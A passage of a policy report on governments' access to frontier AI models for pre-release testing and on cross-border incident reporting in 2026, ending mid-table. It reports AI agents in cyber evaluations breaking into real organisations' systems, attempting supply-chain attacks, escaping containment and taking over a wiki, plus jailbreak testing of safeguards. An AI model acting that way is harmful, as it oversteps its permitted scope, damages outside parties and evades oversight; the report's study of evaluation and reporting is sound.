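Technical help ranges from providing enough server capacity to explaining how the filters work. According to Ticong, by September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it didn't sell, internal security information and data from its filters. Anthropic changed its defences in response to what the researchers found. Outsiders without the developer's information can still attack a model by trial and error, but they will spend much of their time discovering things the developer already knows.

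### Access by agreement and access by law

The AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". The American arrangement is also formally voluntary. In May 2026, developers agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases, but that their reviews could affect how and when models reached the public.

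The EU has written its access to models into law. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if the documents were not enough, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each demand. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

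These powers let the AI Office supervise developers, but the Act does not make a developer wait for the Office's tests before releasing a model. The Office must also consult the board of member states' representatives before it starts an evaluation. It would probably use Article 92 on models already on sale.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act, asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access". RUSI points out that the code does not define the phrase. A developer could call ordinary API access appropriate, but an evaluator using it to test Fable 5.1's cyber skills would be testing Opus 4.8 instead.

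The Act may also not cover the most sensitive models. It mainly covers models that a developer puts on the EU market, and in September only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The AI Office could reply that Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, is on that market, but nobody has tested that argument.

RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to open up to the AI Office because it is a regulator. Its findings could lead to a fine, whereas AISI's will usually lead to a fix. That helps explain why AISI, a British body with no powers, received models earlier in 2026 than the EU did. But the Commission could only start using its enforcement powers on 2 August, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

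### Joint testing before 2026

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Later that year, their AI safety institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The cooperation continued after the administration changed in Washington and both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the lawyer Whittaker, describes a September 2025 update in which Britain's AISI reported a partnership with the American institute on model security, with deep access to developers' systems.

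A wider group began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

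In the network's joint exercises, institutes mostly learn to measure the same thing in the same way. In the first, they ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared results to see how much small differences in method mattered. The second checked whether two models' safeguards worked as well in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, as in English. A third, in 2025, tested whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks.

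The first two exercises used models with downloadable weights, and the third also used some closed models. A cutoff would therefore have done little harm to most of this work. It would do much more harm to the tests that AISI and CAISI run on unreleased American models, because no other country's institute can run them without the developer's permission.

### From April to the June cutoff

In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

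AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same attack, which it completed in two of ten attempts. Digital Today reported that it was slightly ahead on the hardest of the separate cyber tasks, with a success rate of 71.4% against 68.6%. Ten attempts are far too few to rank two models that close together, but the results showed that a second developer had reached about the same level. A developer testing only its own model could not have shown that, and such comparisons are among the most useful things a shared evaluator produces.

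The June 2026 directive came three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* says AISI was reportedly among those affected, but does not say for how long.

AISI had regained access by July, when it was running Mythos 5 in the cyber tests that *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later examined. Ticong also reports that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 while Anthropic was otherwise limiting it to selected American organisations. If AISI regained access no earlier than the first approved American users, it was without the model for two to seven weeks.

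AISI had already done its pre-release test when that interruption came, but Anthropic and the US government were still disputing how serious a jailbreak of Fable 5 was. AISI had just spent days attacking the same safeguards and could have given both sides an independent opinion. Chatham House argued more broadly in July that keeping foreign institutes out weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

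In the first days after the directive, some people also suspected that AISI's own jailbreak had prompted it. SiliconANGLE reported the suspicion but noted that The Wall Street Journal had traced the government's alarm to findings from Amazon. If developers believed that a foreign tester's findings could get their products banned, they would have good reason to show foreign testers less. There is no evidence that this fear influenced later events that year.

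### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 23 July, three weeks after the controls ended, AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model through its own servers on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench uses the 41 Chrome flaws mentioned earlier to score how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards running code of its choice.

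| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (previous best open-weight model) | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best American models but could occasionally complete an attack that no model had finished before April. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI (2026) concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test had no penalty for triggering alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

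The assessment also shows what evaluators lose without a developer's help. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests. Their overall estimate of its cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. They tested the American models with safeguards disabled, which required those developers' help. The comparison therefore covers what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer of the American companies could get from them.

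Working-level cooperation between the two institutes clearly survived June. But this was an easy case, because both governments worry about Chinese cyber capabilities and neither had a company to protect. It is weak evidence about whether Washington would let a British institute see an unreleased American model.

### September

The Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and reported that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist.

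At almost the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The British government was quick to mention this, and told IT Pro that AISI continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic".

As a result, the public got British test results for Astra but the developer's own figures for Mythos 5.1. AISI tested Astra in simulated cyber challenges, using other models to simulate the internet so that Astra could not reach real systems. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects that had nothing to do with its assignment, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Ticong reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but there was no British test to check it against.

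Outside testers helped evaluate Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, according to its system card. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. A second, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. Britain's AISI had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in days. Anthropic may have improved the safeguards since, or AISI may be better at finding such weaknesses. An AISI test of the new model would have helped show which explanation is right.

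In-house tests can also have weaknesses that an outsider would want to fix. In one of Anthropic's cyber benchmarks, the model being tested is also the judge of whether it used the intended flaw. That may work well, but an independent evaluator would have checked its verdicts with a different judge.

The EU's position improved in the same weeks. After months of talks, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after the model's launch, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind in cyber skills, and it treats that lag as time for defenders to prepare. On that estimate, ENISA started with one to four months left. AISI cautions that it made the estimate before any open-weight model had matched the large jump it saw in April, so ENISA may have had longer.

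### The White House request and its reversal

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

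The administration soon dropped the request, and developers could again give Britain early access, according to an 11 October Telegraph report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its pre-release access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Losing access had not made Britain give up on international cooperation. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the government was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

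| Date in 2026 | Model | Access for allied evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | AISI tests it |
| Before 9 June | Fable 5 | AISI attacks its safeguards before launch |
| 12 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Anthropic switches both off; AISI reportedly affected |
| July | Mythos 5 | AISI is testing it again |
| July | Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI test it together |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic releases it without an AISI test |
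| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | AISI tests it before release |
| 10 September | Mythos 5 | ENISA begins testing |
| Late September | New Anthropic and OpenAI models | White House reportedly asks both to hold them back from AISI |
| 11 October | Future models | White House reportedly drops the request |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Unclear whether AISI tested them first |

The last row matters most for judging the reversal. Anthropic's next major launch after Narayan's statement was Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Confirmation that AISI tested either model before release would be good evidence that access had returned. Without that confirmation, the only evidence is a minister's statement and a newspaper report.

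### Why AISI was left out

The Next Web suggested in September that withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI might be a one-off decision and that the next launch would be the test. If Anthropic also withheld its next frontier model, and OpenAI followed, AISI would be losing the access its work depends on. Within two weeks the White House had asked both companies to hold models back, which made a one-off seem less likely. But the October reversal is also evidence against a settled policy of exclusion.

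Government pressure is the best-documented explanation for what happened in late September. It is less clear whether it also explains the case of Mythos 5.1. The official described a policy covering every new frontier model, yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Both facts fit if the policy was that American testers went first. They may have finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI time to test it, but with Mythos 5.1 too late or not at all.

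The two companies may also have responded differently to the same pressure. Anthropic had lost its best models for eighteen days in June, and Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the controls. So Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to avoid anything that might annoy Washington, even without a specific request.

Anthropic could also have held back out of caution. After the July incident in AISI's tests, it paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its security around them, Ticong reports. Having just seen its model attack real people's software during an outside test, it might well have wanted to wait before handing over a stronger one. The main evidence against this is the Financial Times' report that similar American organisations got access. Unless they had better containment than AISI, caution alone doesn't explain why Anthropic treated them differently.

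The model's danger is a weaker explanation. OpenAI shared Astra with AISI even though it judged that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, which means that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed British regulation of online speech, but the official who explained the policy to Politico did not mention it.

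I think pressure from Washington probably explains most of what happened, and that Anthropic's caution after June and July made it quicker to comply. The evidence for Mythos 5.1 is thin, so a statement from the company could easily change this conclusion.

Two widely quoted commentators differ mainly on what to expect next. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. On this view, everyone who relies on the tests loses, including Americans, because the stronger institute did not see the model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the episode "just the start". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access can look like an attempt to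 govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

The White House request two weeks later supported McBride's view, but the request was then withdrawn, which supported those who think the relationship can be repaired. Even if McBride is wrong about where the relationship is heading, an institute that doesn't know before each launch whether it will get the model can't plan its staffing or tests properly.

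### Making tests compulsory

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory.

The argument is strong when a company refuses testing for its own convenience. Britain could require developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it there, and few would give up the British market to avoid a few weeks of testing. A legal duty would also protect a company that wants to cooperate, because the company could tell Washington it had no choice.

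Requiring developers to share a model for testing before they can sell it works much less well when the developer's own government is the obstacle. If the United States forbade a company to share a model with foreigners and Britain required it to, a company selling in Britain would have to break one country's law. European firms faced the same choice over Iran, and most of them obeyed the Americans. The company could also avoid the conflict by not selling in Britain, which would cost it little for a restricted model like Mythos 5.1. Britain could then neither test nor use the model, while attackers elsewhere might still gain access to its abilities.

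Compulsion might also make the tests shallower. Developers gave AISI filter data and unreleased configurations because they wanted its help. A company forced to hand over a model can give only what the law requires, which may be little if the law is as vague as the EU's, which leaves "appropriate access" undefined. A law would have to specify how many days testers get, their access to a version with safeguards off, and the technical support they receive. It would also need testers whom the companies trust with secrets worth billions.

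The negotiated guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend are meant more for defenders and governments than for evaluators, but they could include a place for AISI in each launch schedule. Unlike a British statute, a guarantee would bind Washington as well as the company. But guarantees are hard to get, as the EU found in June.

### Testing models that need no permission

If allies used more open-weight and domestic models, their evaluators would depend less on anyone's consent. An institute that has downloaded a model can test it for as long as it likes. It can also remove the safeguards itself and look inside the model, which a customer of a closed model can't do. AISI says some of its research requires access to weights. No government can withdraw the copy, so another institute can repeat the test years later.

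The safeguards on such models hardly slow evaluators. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers just asked again. The model is also cheap to run, at an estimated $1.19 per full attempt at The Last Ones.

Substituting domestic models would also help shared evaluations in some respects. A British developer would answer to British law, so Washington could not order it to delay AISI's access. Allied institutes could share these models with one another on whatever terms their governments agreed.

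But open-weight models matter less for this purpose, because governments want early tests mainly to learn about new dangers, and those have appeared first in closed American models. If AISI had been able to test only open-weight models in April, it would have learned nothing about the jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. An attacker who gets around an American model's safeguards can use it against a British hospital even if the hospital and AISI run British models.

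Open weights also remove most of the benefit of testing before launch, unless the developer cooperates. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for the weights, giving defenders useful warning. But they could not make Moonshot change anything, and it then published the weights, as TechInformed notes. After that, anyone could remove whatever safeguards the model had. With a closed model, the developer can still repair the filters or withdraw the model after a bad result.

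An ally's institute would therefore still want access to the best American models even if every ministry in its country had stopped using them. Moving away from those models could make access harder to get, since Anthropic has less reason to help a country that buys nothing from it. But developers also benefit from good testers, and Britain's bargaining position depends more on AISI's skill than on how many British firms pay for Claude.

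## What happens to incident reporting across borders

Evaluators need access to a developer's model, but a government can learn about an accident without it if someone who knows what happened is willing to tell. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' real systems during security tests, and outsiders learned about it mainly from what the companies involved chose to publish.

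### Who must report what to whom

The EU AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, contains a third. All other reporting is voluntary, as is the common reporting format offered by the OECD, a body of mostly rich democracies.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can foreign governments see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
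| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
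| SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | No provision for it |
| OECD framework | None | None | None | Its purpose is comparison between countries |
| Voluntary disclosure | The company decides | None | The company decides | Yes, once it is public |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to a category of models defined mainly by how much computing power was used to train them, which includes the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice, which companies choose to sign, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for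 serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Article 73 covers particular uses, such as software that ranks emergency patients. If that software fails, the company that sells it reports to a market surveillance authority (DLA Piper, 2025), even if the software runs on someone else's model.

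SB 53 requires developers to report only four kinds of incident, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Three of them require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and Goodwin (2025) adds that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer therefore doesn't have to report a model that breaks into a company and copies its data, if the model hurts no one and doesn't deceive the developer.

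California's public-records law does not apply to the reports, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. State officials may share them with the federal government, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. An ally can expect at most the anonymised yearly summary that starts in January 2027. California may also accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, so the federal government could take over this reporting channel.

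The OECD's framework lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) said it would align with the framework wherever possible, which would make European reports easier to compare with others. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news, so governments can't learn of an incident from it before the public does. The monitor's entry on the OpenAI case, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is an AI-generated summary.

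OpenAI said in September that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic's June settlement with the Commerce Department created a regular private channel for reporting malicious activity, but only to the US government.

### From break-in to public notice

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models act on outside systems | 11–13 July | From April, with a fourth case in January | 25–28 July |
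| The tester notices | 19–20 July | 23–24 July | 28 July |
| The tester tells those affected | 20 July | 27 July | Before 4 August |
| The tester tells the public | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |

In OpenAI's case, the victim disclosed the attack first. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to connect its models to the attack on 20 July, and the company published its first account on 21 July.

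Three days after that account, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's later technical report supplied the dates and revealed earlier warnings that the account had left out. On 27 June, an alarm had led staff to agents misusing an internal service, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

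OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it checked 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The EU may have heard about both companies' cases before the public did. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article on a site that doesn't identify its publisher, reports that a Commission official said so on 31 July. That is weak evidence, although Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case to the AI Office at some point. Neither company's public account mentions warning any other allied government in advance.

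American legislators don't seem to have been better informed, though the executive branch may have known more. On 31 July the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing, and their letter relied on OpenAI's posts and press reports (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. OpenAI's staff missed the intrusion for about a week, but the company published a day after connecting it to its model. Anthropic published a week after finding cases that went back three months. The Code's deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved, so a stricter deadline would have changed little. A duty to report near misses might have done more, because the warnings of 27 June and 5 July came before the break-in at Hugging Face.

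Meta disclosed a similar case by 6 August, according to a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, The Indian Express reported.

### What AISI found in its own tests

AISI's account is the only one of these that came from a government. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. AISI warns against generalising from so few events in such unusual conditions.

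AISI acknowledged that its staff had not built monitoring to watch the test as it ran, and that in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and told GitHub, where most of the activity took place, before going public. AISI isn't a developer, so neither the European nor the Californian duty applied to it.

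AISI could write this report only because Anthropic and OpenAI had given it their models with the filters off. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a month later, it also removed the chance of a similar British report on the new model. Losing shared evaluations therefore also means losing incident reports that don't depend on the developer's candour.

Outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic correct its own account. In August its staff were collecting records for METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, when they found a batch that their first search had missed. It included records of the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the accidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it withdrew that judgement, because Mythos 5 had ignored good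 evidence that its targets were real.

### Missing reports and the limits of EU law

Other accidents became public only because outsiders looked. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

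It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the European Commission. The Next Web quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived but refused to say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both articles seem to draw on the same Commission briefing. The Next Web's account is somewhat more convincing because it names the spokesperson.

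Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a May case in which independent researchers say its agents tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' other claims. If OpenAI is right, it may not have had to report the case, since the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

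The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in at Hugging Face therefore probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the model that did most of it was an unreleased prototype. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was already on sale in Europe. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) agree in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the case was reportable but warn that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had been testing only the prototype, the same break-in might not have been reportable.

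Lawyers also disagree about where the exemption ends. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and according to MLex (2026), it is unclear whether a contained test becomes a real-world test when the model escapes.

In October the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the Commission's questions among the main developments in late November. The enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

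### How a split market could change reporting

Allies have barely begun to replace American models, so nobody has observed how a split market affects incident reporting. Some of the predicted pressures are already visible in today's market, while others are still hypothetical.

American developers already face conflicting demands from Washington and Brussels, with different thresholds, timelines and penalties, as The Next Web notes. If more countries built their own models, more developers would report only to their own governments. Five national authorities would need 10 agreements to share reports if each pair made its own, and ten authorities would need 45. A common format and a single exchange would avoid most of that work. The OECD has such a format, and the Paris Call of November 2026 promised shared alerts, but neither yet provides a working exchange.

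A split market may leave fewer foreign users to notice a model's faults, though this argument is not yet backed by evidence. Suppose the users in each of five countries have an independent 20% chance of spotting a rare fault in a given year. If all five countries use the same model, the chance that someone spots it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If only one country uses it, the chance is 20%. This reasoning makes sense for faults that appear in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice in Portuguese.

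It makes less sense for the accidents of 2026. Hugging Face, the researchers who found the wiki and the programmer who rejected Mythos 5's malicious code made their discoveries because the model ran into them or their systems, not because they were its customers. An escaped model can reach computers in countries that don't buy it, so foreigners would still notice some accidents after a split, though they might have more trouble finding out whose model it was.

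Secrecy has increased for models and rules, but not yet visibly for incident reports. Anthropic has promised to show US officials its reports on malicious use before publishing them. This gives the officials a chance to ask for changes, though there is no public sign that they have done so. Anthropic's September assessment was detailed and unflattering, but it covered accidents rather than misuse, and readers can't see what a company leaves out of its reports.

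An ally could more easily compel a developer based at home to answer its requests. The AI Office can already demand documents and, in serious cases, ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, according to WSGR. The October requests show that these powers also apply to American companies that want to sell in Europe. But those companies' engineers, servers and records are mostly in the United States, and the US government could forbid the companies to answer. French courts could reach a French developer's staff and records. A small ally whose market is less important than the EU's would gain even more from having a developer at home.

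Two things limit that gain. The exemption for testing applies to European developers too, so moving the prototype from California to Paris would not by itself have made it reportable. A government that has put public money into a national developer may also be reluctant to publicise the developer's failures. No serious accident at an ally's own developer has tested this.

### Whether a report can trigger a cutoff

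The June dispute shows that a safety finding can lead to a cutoff. The finding came from Amazon, a business partner, rather than from Anthropic, so developers learned in part that staying quiet might not help. Partners and outside testers learned that their findings could get a product banned.

A cutoff can also cost a company more than a fine. June's outage lasted eighteen days, or 4.9% of a year, and the largest EU fine for an AI company of this size is 3% of annual turnover. If the withdrawn models brought in about 60% of a company's revenue, an outage that long would cost as much as the maximum fine, even if every customer came back.

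This fear does not seem to be stopping developers from reporting. In July and August, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed accidents far more serious than a disputed jailbreak, and no export order followed. The difference may be that in June officials were worried about America's adversaries, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported. An adversary can use a jailbreak, but mostly cannot use a laboratory accident. Developers may therefore have more reason to hide flaws in their safeguards than to hide accidents.

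Reports have been observed to set off cutoffs, but the claim that developers report less as a result is only an argument. The public record can't settle it, because it includes only the incidents that became public. OpenAI's weeks of silence about the wiki could reflect fear of the US government, but embarrassment or legal caution would explain the silence equally well.

Evaluators could have a similar fear. Four weeks after AISI's critical report on Mythos 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI and, according to The Next Web, gave no reason. If developers punish unwelcome findings by withholding the next model, an institute without legal powers has a reason to soften its reports. However, AISI also criticised GPT-5.6 Sol in that report, though less severely, and OpenAI still gave AISI its next major model.

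### How aviation kept sharing accident data

Küsters suggests aviation as a model because its independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. Airlines also had to learn to share reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had almost hit the same ridge after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning.

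The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has collected more than two million reports.

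Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, contains the main rules for investigating air accidents across borders. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, have a right to take part. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

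These rules have worked between enemies, though not smoothly. In January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. The aircraft was a Boeing, so Iran notified American investigators, who appointed a representative. Iran at first refused to give the Americans the flight recorders and delayed for months, but French investigators read them in Paris in July. The rules worked much less well in 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and hid its recorders for nearly ten years. In both cases, the state that controlled the evidence had shot down the plane, so it had a reason to withhold that evidence.

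Cooperation survived partly because it had a narrow purpose and because countries had the right to take part before each dispute began. It probably mattered more that almost all countries fly the same few types of aircraft, so a fault found in Indonesia may also endanger passengers in Canada. Countries would have less incentive to cooperate on AI incidents if the market were divided into national models, since a flaw in a Korean model may not exist in a French one.

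It would not remove the incentive, because developers train and test their models in similar ways. Anthropic found its own break-ins by looking for what OpenAI had described, even though the two companies had different models and test systems. A private report from OpenAI to the AI Office would not have prompted that search unless officials had passed it on.

AI developers have started to use something like independent investigators. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic gave METR access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI planned a METR review of its own incident. METR may therefore see evidence from all three organisations, which no government is known to have done. But METR works by agreement with the organisations it investigates, whereas Annex 13 gives a foreign government a place in the investigation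 regardless of the manufacturer's wishes.

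## What happens to common safety norms when more countries build models

Common safety norms for developers include publishing a framework for handling dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders test a model before release, and withholding skills that would mostly help attackers. Laws require some of these practices in some places, but many are only promises. A developer can follow a norm whether or not foreigners can use its models, so a cutoff doesn't end a norm the way it ends an evaluation. But cutoffs may lead more countries to build models, and a larger number of competing developers may be less careful.

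### A model of racing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns that worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

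Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

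se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless, while reducing safety improves its chance of winning as much as before.

The result changes if teams know more, dislike each other less, or differ more in skill. The table applies the paper's formulas to two settings.

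| Setting | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
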